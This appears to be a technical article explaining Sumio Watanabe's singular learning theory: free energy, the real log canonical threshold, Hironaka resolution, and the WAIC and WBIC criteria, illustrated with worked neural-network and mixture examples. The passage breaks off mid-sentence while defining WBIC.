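# Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory: free energy, the real log canonical threshold and Bayesian generalization

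## Before 1999: why standard model selection theory excludes neural networks

Singular learning theory is a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning that Sumio Watanabe, then at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, began to publish in the late 1990s. It describes how learning behaves, as data accumulate, in models whose parameters the data cannot uniquely determine. In neural networks, the best-known case, many different settings of the weights compute exactly the same function, so no amount of data can single one out. Classical statistics assumes that this does not happen. Two widely used tools for choosing between models, the Akaike information criterion (AIC, 1974) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC, 1978), rely on that assumption, and both measure a model's complexity by counting its parameters. Watanabe's central theorem replaces half the parameter count in BIC with a geometric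 quantity, the real log canonical threshold. A replacement is needed because the classical argument fails at one identifiable step.

### Free energy and generalization error

A statistical model p(x|w) is a family of probability distributions for an observation x, one for each value of the parameter w. The parameter is a list of d numbers, which in a neural network are the weights. The n training samples X₁, …, Xₙ are drawn independently from an unknown distribution q(x), called the truth. The truth is realizable if p(x|w) equals q(x) for some w. A Bayesian also chooses a prior φ(w), which weights the parameters before the data arrive. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood p(X₁|w)···p(Xₙ|w) and rescaling gives the posterior, the weighting after the data. The Bayesian prediction for a new sample is the average of p(x|w) over the posterior.

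The log loss of a parameter w on a sample x is −log p(x|w), which is small when the model assigns x a high probability. Its average over the training samples is Lₙ(w), and its average over the true distribution is L(w). If w₀ is a parameter that minimizes L, then K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀) is the average excess loss of w over the best parameter. In the realizable case, K(w) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

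There are two ways to score a model together with its prior. The free energy is minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model and prior assign to the whole data set:

F = −log ∫ φ(w) p(X₁|w)···p(Xₙ|w) dw

The generalization error G is the average log loss of the Bayesian prediction on a new sample, minus L(w₀). Lower is better for both G and the free energy F. The probability of n + 1 samples is the probability of the first n times the predicted probability of the next one. Taking negative logarithms shows that F grows with each new sample by the log loss of predicting it. Averaged over data sets, G at sample size n is therefore F(n+1) − F(n) − L(w₀).

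F is a running total, and G is roughly its current rate of increase. A model with a vague prior may predict the first twenty samples badly and the rest very well. Its free energy permanently includes those early losses, but its generalization error at n = 10,000 does not. In *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022), Watanabe therefore treats F and G as different measures, minimized by different choices of model and prior. More data need not remove this difference. In *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (2022), Watanabe considers an adjustable number in the prior and finds that the value with the highest marginal likelihood does not converge to the value that gives the best predictions.

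### The regular case

Classical theory covers the case where exactly one parameter w₀ minimizes L and the loss curves upward from it in every direction. This means that the Hessian J, the matrix of second derivatives of L at w₀, is positive definite (all its eigenvalues are positive). When the truth is realizable, J equals the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the model's distribution changes as the parameter moves. If this matrix has a zero eigenvalue, the parameter can move in some direction without changing the distribution to first order. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere, and singular otherwise.

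In the regular case the free energy follows from a Gaussian integral. Let ŵ be the maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter with the lowest training loss. For large n only parameters close to ŵ matter, and there the loss is nearly a quadratic bowl:

nLₙ(w) ≈ nLₙ(ŵ) + (n/2)(w − ŵ)ᵀ J (w − ŵ)

The likelihood is the exponential of minus this expression, so the posterior is approximately a normal distribution centred at ŵ, with a width of order 1/√n. Integrating the bell curve over d dimensions gives

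∫ φ(w) exp(−nLₙ(w)) dw ≈ exp(−nLₙ(ŵ)) · φ(ŵ) · (2π/n)^(d/2) · (det J)^(−1/2)

and minus the logarithm of this is

F ≈ nLₙ(ŵ) + (d/2) log n + terms that stay bounded as n grows.

Dropping the bounded terms leaves BIC, which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978 (many textbooks define it as twice this quantity). Levine (2026) interprets the penalty geometrically in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians. The posterior occupies a ball of radius about 1/√n, whose prior volume is of order n^(−d/2), and minus the logarithm of that volume is (d/2) log n. Each parameter adds (1/2) log n to the penalty, or about 3.5 when n is 1,000.

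The same formula gives the average generalization error of Bayesian prediction in a regular model. This error is the increase in (d/2) log n when n increases by one, which is about d/(2n). With ten parameters and 1,000 samples, the average excess loss is about 0.005.

AIC also aims at prediction, but it starts from the maximum likelihood estimate ŵ. In a regular and realizable case with d parameters and n samples, ŵ partly fits the noise, so on average its training loss is d/(2n) lower than that of the best parameter and its loss on new data is d/(2n) higher. AIC therefore adds the total gap, d/n, to the training loss. Hirotugu Akaike's original version multiplies this sum by 2n. Watanabe (2024) notes in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* that if the truth is not realizable, a corrected version from Takeuchi replaces d with the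 trace of a product of two matrices, one of which is the inverse of the Hessian.

The two penalties can lead to opposite choices. Suppose one regular model has two more parameters than another and a best achievable loss that is 0.01 lower. The larger model predicts better on average once n exceeds 100, because 0.01 is then greater than 1/n. Its free energy is lower only once n exceeds about 650, where 0.01·n overtakes log n (ignoring the bounded terms). Between those sample sizes, the smaller model has the lower F even though the larger one has the lower G on average.

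### The smallest network that breaks the argument

Take a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output, whose two weights simply multiply:

y = abx + noise

Let the noise be normal with variance 1, let x² average 2, and let the true function be zero, so that y is nothing but noise. For two normal distributions with variance 1, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is half the squared distance between their means. Here that is (abx)²/2, and averaging over x gives

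K(a, b) = a²b²

This is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the best parameters form a cross, made up of the two coordinate axes, rather than a single point. The Hessian of K has 2b² and 2a² on the diagonal and 4ab off it. At a point such as (1, 0), one eigenvalue is 2 and the other, in the direction along the axis, is zero. At the centre of the cross, every entry is zero, so the loss has no quadratic part there, and det J, which the Gaussian formula raises to the power −1/2, is zero. BIC would still give this network a penalty of log n for its two parameters, but the derivation of BIC does not apply here.

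The posterior cannot be close to any normal distribution, even a very elongated one. Every point on the cross gives the data the same likelihood, so under a flat prior the posterior density at (1, 0) equals the density at (0, 1). Halfway between them, at (½, ½), K is 1/16, so with 1,000 samples the density there is lower by a factor of roughly e⁶², with some sampling noise in the exponent. A normal density cannot dip like this because its logarithm is concave, which makes the density at the midpoint at least as high as at the lower of the two ends.

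More data do not fix this, because the posterior remains a cross at every sample size. The region with K below 1/n is where |ab| is less than 1/√n. At n = 10,000, it extends 0.01 to either side of the arm at a = 1, but 0.1 in each coordinate along the diagonal through the centre. As n grows, the arms get thinner and the middle shrinks more slowly, at the rate n^(−1/4).

Setting c = ab turns this model into y = cx, which is regular and has one parameter, although a flat prior on a and b is not a flat prior on c. The substitution works because the output depends only on the product ab, but this approach does not work in general. Merging parameters that give the same distribution makes the map from parameters to distributions one-to-one, but Watanabe points out that the merged space is infinite-dimensional around a singularity, so the problem is no easier.

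The Hessian can be singular even when the true function is not zero. If the true function is y = x, the best parameters form the curve ab = 1, which has no crossing, but the loss is still flat along the curve, so the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue. A true function close to zero is also hard to distinguish from zero until the sample is large. With 10,000 samples, the standard error of the slope is about 0.007, so a true slope of 0.001 is practically undetectable and the posterior still looks like the cross.

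### Hidden structure makes a model singular

The abx network is small, but many larger models fail in the same way. Watanabe lists artificial neural networks, normal and binomial mixtures, reduced rank regression, Bayesian networks and hidden Markov models as singular, and gives the same reason for all of them. A model designed to extract hidden structure from data has hidden layers or hidden variables, and "it naturally becomes singular". Its parameters describe structure that we can observe only indirectly. When the true distribution has less of that structure than the model allows, the data can't determine the surplus parameters.

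Kenji Fukumizu works through two examples in *Likelihood Ratio of Unidentifiable Models and Multilayer Neural Networks*. The first is a network with two tanh hidden units when the true function needs only one. One unit can have output weight zero, which leaves its input weight and bias arbitrary, or both units can copy the true one and split its output weight in any proportion. Each option gives a continuous set of equally good parameters. The second example is a mixture of two distributions when the data come from only one. Either the two components coincide and the mixing proportion is arbitrary, or one component has proportion zero and its location is arbitrary.

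Reduced rank regression is the abx network with matrices in place of numbers. It predicts several outputs from several inputs through a product of two matrices, and inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between the factors leaves the product unchanged. In a hidden Markov model, which describes a sequence using unobserved states, two states that behave identically can replace one without changing the distribution of the sequence. By contrast, ordinary linear regression is regular as long as no input is a linear combination of the others.

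This is a particular problem for model selection, such as deciding whether a network needs another hidden unit. If the smaller network can already represent the true distribution, the larger one is singular for that distribution, so the theory behind AIC and BIC fails in the comparison people most want to use them for.

### Warnings before 1999

Statisticians had found parts of the problem well before Watanabe's theorem. In 1985, J. A. Hartigan showed that likelihood theory fails for normal mixtures. When a two-component mixture is fitted to data from a single component, classical theory predicts that the gain in log likelihood settles to a chi-square distribution as the sample grows. Hartigan proved that the gain grows without limit instead. Fukumizu generalizes the mechanism. A fit can place the extra component anywhere, and distant positions offer nearly independent chances to match the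 noise. The largest of m independent standard normal draws is about √(2 log m), so the best match keeps improving as more positions become available. The growth is extremely slow (Hartigan conjectured log log n, which later authors proved), but no fixed correction can account for it.

In 1993 Hagiwara, Toda and Usui described a problem with using AIC to determine the structure of a layered neural network. The standard derivation of AIC needs the inverse of the information matrix, which may not exist for such a network. Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari (1994), in *Network Information Criterion*, extended AIC to choose the number of hidden units, allowing for true distributions outside the model and for general loss functions. Their criterion still relied on a classical asymptotic expansion, and Hagiwara, Hayasaka and colleagues (2001), in *Upper bound of the expected training error of neural network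 regression*, recall the objection that this expansion is invalid when the target function belongs to the assumed family of networks. Fukumizu showed that in a network with at least two superfluous hidden units, the gain in log likelihood from fitting noise reaches some fixed multiple of log n with a probability that does not vanish as the sample size n grows, whereas AIC allows only a constant amount per parameter.

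Fukumizu also established exactly when the information matrix of a three-layer perceptron (a network with one hidden layer) is singular. *Active Learning in Multilayer Perceptrons*, from 1995, states the theorem, and the full proof followed in 1996. The matrix is singular if and only if some hidden unit has all-zero input weights, has all-zero output weights, or duplicates another unit up to sign. These are exactly the cases in which the network could lose a hidden unit and still compute the same function.

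Fukumizu responded by removing such units during training, which keeps the matrix invertible, and tested the method on a network with three hidden units and a true function that needed one. The algorithm used the inverse matrix to select training inputs, and the pruned network learned well from them. But pruning has to determine how many hidden units the network needs before the regular theory applies, and people were using AIC and BIC to determine that number.

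## 1999 to 2009: the free energy theorem and the real log canonical threshold

Watanabe's theorem applies to the network as it stands, without pruning. It gives the free energy of a singular model even when nobody knows how many hidden units are superfluous:

F = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + Oₚ(1)

Here w₀ is a best parameter, and nLₙ(w₀) is its total loss on the n training samples. The real log canonical threshold λ is a positive rational number, and the multiplicity m is a whole number from 1 to d. Oₚ(1) is a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as n grows. A regular model has λ = d/2 and m = 1, which gives the BIC penalty.

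The theorem took about ten years to reach this form. In *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation* (1999), Watanabe proved it for realizable truths and for the free energy averaged over data sets, and gave an algorithm from algebraic geometry for computing λ and m. A companion paper, *Algebraic Analysis for Non-regular Learning Machines* (1999), stated the general bounds λ ≤ d/2 and m ≤ d. The journal version, *Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines*, followed in 2001. Watanabe's 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, treated F as a random variable, which matters in practice because a statistician has one data set rather than an average over many. In 2010 Watanabe extended the theory to truths that the model can't reproduce, under an extra condition on the variance of the log likelihood.

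### Three ways to define λ

The most intuitive definition uses volume. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of the parameters with K(w) ≤ ε, those within ε of the best loss. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c. A small λ means that nearly optimal parameters are plentiful. In a regular model they fill a ball of radius about √ε in d dimensions, so the exponent is d/2.

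The abx network with a true function of zero has K = a²b². Suppose the prior is uniform on the square where a and b both run from −1 to 1. The region K ≤ ε is where |ab| ≤ √ε, and its prior probability is exactly √ε · (1 + ½ log 1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. At n = 10,000, the region with K below 1/n contains about 5.6% of the prior probability. For the regular loss K = a² + b², the corresponding region is a small disc with 0.008% of the prior probability, about 700 times less.

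The definition that Watanabe used in the first proofs looks more abstract. It starts from the zeta function

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw

The integral is finite when z has a positive real part, and a unique analytic continuation extends it to the rest of the complex plane, apart from isolated poles where it becomes infinite. All the poles are negative rational numbers. The largest is −λ, and its order is m. For K = a²b² the integral splits into two identical factors, each equal to 1/(2z + 1), so

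ζ(z) = 1/(2z + 1)²

This has a pole of order 2 at z = −1/2, in agreement with the volume calculation.

The agreement follows from writing ζ in terms of the derivative of V. Let v(t) be that derivative, the prior mass per unit of K at K = t. Physicists call v a density of states. Then ζ(z) is the integral of t^z v(t), and a term t^(λ−1) in v contributes 1/(z + λ), which has a pole at z = −λ. Each factor of log t raises the order of the pole by one.

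The remaining definition is the one people use for calculations. In 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved that a change of coordinates w = g(u) can turn any analytic function K ≥ 0 into a product of powers. "Analytic" means that a convergent power series gives the function near every point. Several overlapping coordinate patches, called charts, may be necessary, and in each of them

K(g(u)) = u₁^(2k₁) ··· u_d^(2k_d)

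φ(g(u)) |g′(u)| = b(u) |u₁^(h₁) ··· u_d^(h_d)|

where the k's and h's are whole numbers (zero allowed), b(u) is positive, and |g′(u)| is the factor by which the change of coordinates stretches volume. Integrating K^z in one chart gives a product of terms like 1/(2k_j z + h_j + 1), so the poles lie at −(h_j + 1)/(2k_j). Therefore λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates and charts, and m is the largest number of coordinates in a single chart that attain it. A given K has infinitely many resolutions, but they all lead to the same λ and m, because the zeta function does not depend on the coordinates.

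### The proof

Subtracting nLₙ(w₀) from F leaves minus the logarithm of

Z = ∫ exp(−nKₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

where Kₙ(w) = Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w₀) is the excess loss on the training data. The task is to find how fast Z shrinks.

Where K is above a fixed ε, the integrand is exponentially small in n, and sampling noise is too small to offset this. With ε = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the integrand is around e⁻¹⁰⁰. The integral over the remaining parameters shrinks only like a power of n, so parameters with small K contribute nearly all of the integral when n is large.

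Hironaka's theorem gives a change of coordinates that makes K a product of powers on each of finitely many charts. The network with K = a²b² needs no change because K already has this form. Both k's are 1 and both h's are 0, so (h + 1)/(2k) is 1/2 for each coordinate.

The density of states v(t) is proportional to t^(λ−1) (−log t)^(m−1) near t = 0. For K = a²b² this holds exactly, with v(t) = ¼ t^(−1/2) (−log t).

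**Integrate.** Ignoring noise for the moment, Z is the integral of e^(−nt) v(t). Substituting t = s/n takes the powers of n outside:

Z ≈ constant · n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1)

The negative logarithm of this is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n. For the abx network at n = 10,000, the penalty is 4.6 − 2.2, or about 2.4, compared with 9.2 for a regular model with two parameters. These figures leave out constants, but the gap is similar when both noise-free integrals are evaluated in full, which gives 3.0 and 9.5.

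**Put the noise back.** This is the hard step, and the reason why the geometry cannot stop at volumes. The training loss differs from its average by random noise, which is largest relative to K exactly where K is small. In the new coordinates, write u^k for the product of the u_j^(k_j), so that K = u^(2k). Then

nKₙ(g(u)) = n u^(2k) − √n u^k ξₙ(u)

where ξₙ(u) is a random function that converges to a Gaussian process, a random function whose values are jointly normal. In the original coordinates, the noise divided by √K may have no limit at the singularity, because its value depends on the direction of approach. After the resolution it extends smoothly. Now set t = n u^(2k). The exponent becomes −t + √t ξₙ(u), in which n no longer appears except through ξₙ. Since √t ξ is never larger in size than (t + ξ²)/2, the noise can change Z only by a factor that depends on the largest value of ξₙ.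 That factor stays bounded in probability, and its logarithm goes into the Oₚ(1) remainder.

Levine notes that the limiting remainder in a regular model is a constant minus half a chi-square variable with d degrees of freedom, whereas in a singular model it depends on the whole Gaussian process.

### An example that needs a resolution

In the WBIC paper, published in 2013, Watanabe works through a loss with three parameters whose λ is harder to guess:

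K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴

K is zero on the a-axis and the b-axis. At the origin, where they cross, the only quadratic term is c², so the Hessian has one non-zero eigenvalue. The correct coefficient of log n is 3/4. BIC would give 3/2, because there are three parameters, and counting only the curved direction would give 1/2.

The chart that decides it keeps a and b and replaces c with a new coordinate u through c = ab(bu − 1). Then ab + c = ab²u, and

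K = a²b⁴(1 + u²), with volume factor |a|b²

The factor 1 + u² is never zero, so it doesn't affect the exponents. The ratio (h + 1)/(2k) is (1 + 1)/2 = 1 for a and (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4 for b. No other chart gives a lower value, so the threshold is 3/4. A rule in Watanabe's 2024 review confirms this. When a loss is a sum of parts in separate variables, its threshold is the sum of their thresholds, and when it is a product of such parts, its threshold is the smallest of theirs. With c′ = ab + c as a variable, K is c′² + a²b⁴. The first part contributes 1/2 and the second contributes 1/4, the smaller of 1/2 and 1/4, for a total of 3/4.

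The a-axis is more degenerate than the b-axis. The local value of λ is 3/4 near a point on the a-axis, but 1 near a point on the b-axis away from the origin. All these parameters give the same distribution, yet the posterior weight near the b-axis shrinks relative to the weight near the a-axis, roughly like n^(−1/4). The more degenerate solutions get more posterior weight because more of the prior lies close to them.

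### From free energy to generalization error

The average generalization error is the growth of the average free energy from one sample to the next. Measuring F from the best achievable loss,

E[Gₙ] = E[Fₙ₊₁] − E[Fₙ] ≈ λ log(n + 1) − λ log n ≈ λ/n

For the abx network at n = 10,000, this is 0.00005, half the value for a regular model with two parameters. The log log term subtracts (m − 1)/(n log n), about 0.00001 here.

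This argument is heuristic because the free energy theorem bounds the remainder but doesn't guarantee that it changes slowly. If the remainder contained the term (−1)ⁿ/√n, which tends to zero, the difference between successive values would be about 0.02 at n = 10,000, or 400 times λ/n when λ = 1/2. The theorem does imply that if n·E[Gₙ] has a limit, the limit must be λ, because the errors have to add up to λ log n, but it doesn't establish that the limit exists.

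Watanabe knew about the gap, because the *2000 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* for the grant behind this research, held in the Japanese grant database KAKEN, lists a rigorous derivation of the prediction error as work for the following year. Later papers supplied it. *A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem* (Watanabe, 2009; published in 2010) proved the limit for regression with normal noise and a realizable truth. *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory* (Watanabe, 2010) covered unrealizable truths as well.

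Both proofs work out the errors directly from the rescaled posterior, in which t = nK has a limiting distribution, rather than by taking differences of F. A single parameter drawn from the posterior has an average excess loss of about (λ + ν)/n, where ν is the singular fluctuation, a measure of how much the log likelihoods vary over the posterior. Averaging the predictions over the posterior reduces this loss by ν/n, which leaves λ/n to leading order at β = 1 (ordinary Bayes).

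### What the theorem assumes

The parameter set has to be compact, meaning closed and bounded, because infinity is in general a singularity, as *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) explains. For example, suppose a normal model has mean 1/w with w ≥ 1, the true mean is zero, and the prior on w has the tail of a normal distribution. Then K is 1/(2w²), which approaches zero only as w goes to infinity, where the prior density is close to zero. The posterior peaks near w = n^(1/4), where the gain in fit from a larger w balances the loss in prior density, and the penalty is about √n. At n = 10,000 that is 100, whereas (d/2) log n is 4.6. Compactness also rules out the distant positions that made the likelihood gain in Hartigan's mixtures grow without limit.

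The log likelihood has to be an analytic function of the parameters, not just a smooth one. Suppose K(w) were exp(−1/w²), which is smooth but flatter at zero than any power of w. Under a uniform prior on [−1, 1], K would be below 1/10,000 with probability about a third, and V(ε) would shrink more slowly than any positive power of ε, so there would be no positive λ. The condition also excludes networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and have a kink at zero, unless a separate argument covers them. The results on generalization error also need the log likelihood ratio to have finite moments up to the sixth order or higher, depending on the proof.

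λ can fall below d/2 only if the prior is positive at the singularity. This excludes Jeffreys' prior, a standard "objective" choice proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. The determinant is zero at singularities, so the prior vanishes where nearly optimal parameters are most plentiful. Watanabe states that λ is then at least d/2. For the abx network, Jeffreys' prior is zero everywhere because the two weights are always partly redundant, but the density |ab| on the same square imitates the effect by vanishing at the singularities. The zeta function becomes 1/(z + 1)², so λ rises from 1/2 to 1 and the leading term of the generalization error doubles.

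### When the variance condition fails

The last condition concerns the log likelihood ratio f = log p(x|w₀) − log p(x|w), whose mean is K(w). The theorem requires the mean of f² to be at most a constant times K(w). Then, at a parameter where nK is about 1, the random part of the total log likelihood is also about 1. Without the condition, it may be impossible to divide the random part by u^k in the last step of the proof.

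The condition always holds when the truth is realizable by the model or regular for it. It can fail when the truth is neither, and this exception is important because real data are rarely realizable.

Watanabe gives an example of failure with a single best distribution. The truth is a standard normal distribution in the plane, centred at the origin. The model is a normal distribution with the same spread, centred at (a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)). Near a = 0 this curve of centres follows the unit circle so closely that the excess loss K is only a⁴/2, even though the distribution changes to first order in a. The noise therefore grows like a, while K grows like a⁴. They balance when a is of order n^(−1/6), and the generalization error has order n^(−2/3) instead of 1/n. At β = 1 this error is negative, so the Bayesian average predicts better than any single parameter of the model.

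Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, study models with several different distributions that are equally good. Their example fits one sigmoid curve, an S-shaped step, to a function that ramps up on the left, stays flat and ramps down on the right. The sigmoid can match either ramp but not both, so there are two best parameters that give different predictions. The average free energy then acquires a new term:

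E[F] = nL(w₀) − μ√n + λ̂ log n − (m̂ − 1) log log n + O(1)

Here μ is positive, and λ̂ and m̂ are averages of the local values. The new term arises because the two total training losses differ by chance, by an amount of order √n, and the free energy tracks the lower one. Nagayasu and Watanabe averaged F over at least 10,000 simulated data sets for each sample size, from 100 to 600. The gap between simulation and formula stayed roughly constant, as expected for an O(1) remainder.

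If the generalization error has an expansion, its leading term is −μ/(2√n) rather than λ/n, so Bayesian prediction is again better than prediction with the best single parameter. Nagayasu and Watanabe attribute this to the posterior concentrating on whichever distribution fits the sample better. That explains the free energy but not the improved prediction, because the distribution that fits the sample better predicts new data no better than the other. Prediction improves because, with a probability of order 1/√n, the two training losses are almost equal. The posterior then gives substantial weight to both distributions, and their mixture predicts better than either one.

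### Bounds at finite sample sizes

Everything so far holds as n goes to infinity with the model fixed. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, object that the Oₚ(1) remainder gives no control at any particular n, and that the limit does not describe models with far more parameters than samples. They prove a bound that holds at finite n with probability at least 1 − δ. PAC-Bayes bounds limit the average risk of parameters drawn from a posterior, and a Gibbs posterior weights parameters by exp(−ω · total loss), so the learning rate ω plays the part of β. The average excess risk is at most

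2 / ((1 − ωL/2) ωn) · [λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + log(2/δ) + C]

where the number L (not the loss function) comes from a condition much like the variance condition above, and C does not depend on n. Wang and Yang's proof replaces the empirical risk with its average before any geometry enters, so they need no Gaussian process.

The bound is much looser, however, because it shrinks like (log n)/n rather than 1/n and has large constants. For squared loss with predictions between −1 and 1 and noise of variance 1, Wang and Yang's formulas give L = 36, and the factor in front of the bracket is at least 144/n. They also require ω below about 0.056, so the theorem does not cover ordinary Bayesian inference with that noise, which corresponds to ω = 0.5.

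The constant C also limits the bound's usefulness for very large models. For example, Wang and Yang apply the bound to matrix completion, where the model fills in a d₁ × d₂ table as a product of two matrices with inner dimension H. The model has H(d₁ + d₂) parameters, and λ can be far below half that number. But their estimate of C grows faster than the parameter count, like H²(d₁ + d₂) times a logarithm. On that estimate, the bound becomes informative only once the samples outnumber the parameters.

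## 2010 to 2018: WAIC and WBIC, two criteria computed from data

Applying the free energy theorem to real data requires knowing λ, which depends on the unknown true distribution. For example, a reduced rank regression with six inputs, six outputs and rank 6 has λ = 18 if the true rank is 6, but λ = 17 if it is 3. Watanabe avoided this problem with two criteria that are computed from the training data alone, without λ. The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) estimates the generalization loss, and the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) estimates the free energy.

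### From training loss to WAIC

The posterior at inverse temperature β weights each parameter by the prior times the likelihood to the power β. The training loss T is the average log loss of the resulting Bayesian prediction on the training samples, and the training error is T − Lₙ(w₀). The functional variance V is the sum, over the n training samples Xᵢ, of the variance of log p(Xᵢ|w) under the posterior. The singular fluctuation ν is the limit of β/2 times the average of V as n grows. Unlike λ, ν can depend on β.

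Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, gives the limits of the two average errors:

n · E[generalization error] → (λ − ν)/β + ν

n · E[training error] → (λ − ν)/β − ν

They differ by 2ν, which is also the limiting average of βV. Adding βV/n to the training loss therefore closes the gap:

WAIC = T + (β/n) V

The average of WAIC matches the average generalization loss up to an error smaller than 1/n. This holds under the same kind of conditions as the free energy theorem, including the variance condition.

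In a regular model the posterior is nearly normal with covariance J⁻¹/(nβ), where J is the Hessian. Let I be the covariance matrix of the gradient of log p(x|w) at w₀. Then V is close to tr(IJ⁻¹)/β, so ν = ½ tr(IJ⁻¹). The 2010 paper omits the ½, which must be a mistake, because I = J when the truth is realizable, and without it ν would be d instead of the d/2 that the paper gives for this case. At β = 1 the WAIC penalty V/n approaches Takeuchi's correction to AIC, or AIC's d/n if the truth is realizable.

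### WAIC and cross-validation

Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each sample from a posterior fitted to the other n − 1 and averages the log losses. At β = 1, removing Xᵢ from the data amounts to dividing the posterior by p(Xᵢ|w) and renormalizing, so the cross-validation loss is the average over i of log E[1/p(Xᵢ|w)], where E is the average over the full posterior.

This makes the comparison with WAIC a matter of Taylor series. Let R(α) be the average over i of log E[p(Xᵢ|w)^α]. The cross-validation loss is R(−1), the training loss is −R(1), and V/n is the second derivative R″(0). Expanding around zero gives

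cross-validation = −R′ + R″/2 − R‴/6 + R⁗/24 + …

WAIC = −R′ + R″/2 − R‴/6 − R⁗/24 + …

The first three terms agree, and the difference is about R⁗/12, which is of order 1/n². At other temperatures the third-derivative terms do not cancel and the difference can be of order n^(−3/2).

Watanabe's second theorem is less comfortable for anyone choosing a model. Define the cross-validation error as the cross-validation loss minus Lₙ(w₀). At β = 1,

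generalization error + cross-validation error = 2λ/n + a smaller remainder

The generalization error and the cross-validation error each average λ/n, but on a given data set one is high when the other is low. For example, in a normal model with variance 1 and an unknown mean, if the true mean is zero and the sample mean is x̄, the generalization error is about x̄²/2 and the cross-validation error is about 1/n − x̄²/2. A sample mean far from zero makes the predictions worse, but it also lets the model fit the sample better than the true distribution does, which lowers the cross-validation error.

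Choosing the model with the lowest WAIC therefore reduces the generalization loss on average, but not necessarily for the data set at hand. If λ were known, λ/n would be half as far from the error for this data set as the cross-validation estimate is.

### Why DIC fails, and a test on a tanh network

In 2010 many Bayesians used the deviance information criterion (DIC), which David Spiegelhalter and colleagues introduced in 2002. It measures complexity by comparing the average loss over the posterior with the loss at the average parameter. That comparison makes sense only if the average parameter is a good one. In the abx network with true function y = x, the best parameters form the two branches of ab = 1. Under a symmetric prior, the average over both branches is (0, 0), which predicts zero everywhere and has an excess loss of 1. DIC subtracts that loss twice, so it is too low by about 2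 at every sample size.

DIC can also be wrong in a regular model when the model doesn't contain the true distribution. Suppose the model is normal with variance 1 but the data have variance 4. Then λ = 1/2 and ν = 2. Relative to the best loss, the generalization error averages 0.5/n. Watanabe shows that DIC averages (3λ − 2ν)/n relative to the same loss, which here is −2.5/n.

Watanabe tested the criteria on a network with three inputs, three outputs and three tanh hidden units, which has 18 weights. The true network had one hidden unit. He drew 100 data sets of 200 samples and approximated each posterior with 2,000 parameter vectors from ten separate sampling runs. All criterion values below are relative to the loss of the true distribution on the training data.

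| Quantity | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization error | 0.0264 | 0.0120 |
| Training error | −0.0511 | 0.0165 |
| Cross-validation | 0.0298 | 0.0137 |
| WAIC | 0.0278 | 0.0134 |
| DIC | −35.1077 | 19.1350 |
| DIC, variance version | 0.0415 | 0.0235 |
| Generalization error + cross-validation | 0.0562 | 0.0071 |

WAIC and cross-validation were both close to the generalization error on average, and their correlation with each other was 0.996. The correlation between WAIC and the generalization error was −0.873, as the second theorem predicts. The DIC figure implies that the average parameter had an excess loss of about 17.5. The variance version of DIC uses the posterior variance of the total log likelihood instead of the average parameter, which avoids that large loss but still overshoots by more than half.

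From these runs Watanabe estimated λ at 5.6 and ν at 7.9, whereas both would be 9 in a regular model with 18 parameters. Adding d/n = 0.09 instead of V/n to the training error would have given an estimate of 0.039, almost 50% too high. Even adding the correct constant, 2ν/n, would have given a noisier estimate than WAIC, because the training error varied more between data sets than WAIC did.

### Maximum likelihood against Bayes

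Watanabe also states that maximum likelihood generalizes worse than Bayesian prediction in singular models, because its error depends on the maximum of a Gaussian process. In the resolved coordinates from the proof of the free energy theorem, with s = √n u^k, the total excess training loss near a best parameter is s² − sξ, where ξ is the noise at that location. The minimum is at s = ξ/2, where the total training loss falls by ξ²/4 and the true excess loss nK is also ξ²/4.

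Maximum likelihood picks the location where ξ² is largest, where the noise is most misleading, whereas Bayesian prediction averages over locations. In the realizable case, ξ²/4 averages 1/2 at any one location, but the largest of 100 independent values of ξ²/4 averages about 3.8.

The size of the disadvantage depends on how much the noise varies along the set of best parameters. In the abx network with a true function of zero, the noise affects only the product ab, so every part of the cross offers the same chance of fitting it. Maximum likelihood and Bayes then have the same leading error, 1/(2n). Watanabe's statement is more reliable for models such as mixtures, where a superfluous component can fit noise in many places.

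### Free energy from a single temperature

WAIC says nothing about the free energy, which is an integral over the whole parameter space and hard to compute from posterior samples. Watanabe found a shortcut in the 2013 WBIC paper. Define

F(β) = −log ∫ exp(−βnLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

Then F(0) = 0 and F(1) is the free energy F. The slope of F(β) is the average of nLₙ(w) over the posterior at inverse temperature β. By the mean value theorem, the slope equals F at some β\* between 0 and 1. The slope falls as β rises, because its derivative is minus a variance, so only one such β\* exists.

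The density of states shows where β\* lies. Near the best loss, the prior mass at K = t is proportional to t^(λ−1), apart from logarithms. Multiplying by exp(−βnt) gives nK a gamma distribution with mean λ/β. Ignoring noise, the average of nLₙ(w) is therefore about nLₙ(w₀) + λ/β. This matches the free energy, nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n, when β = 1/log n. Watanabe proved that β\* log n tends to 1 in probability, and defined

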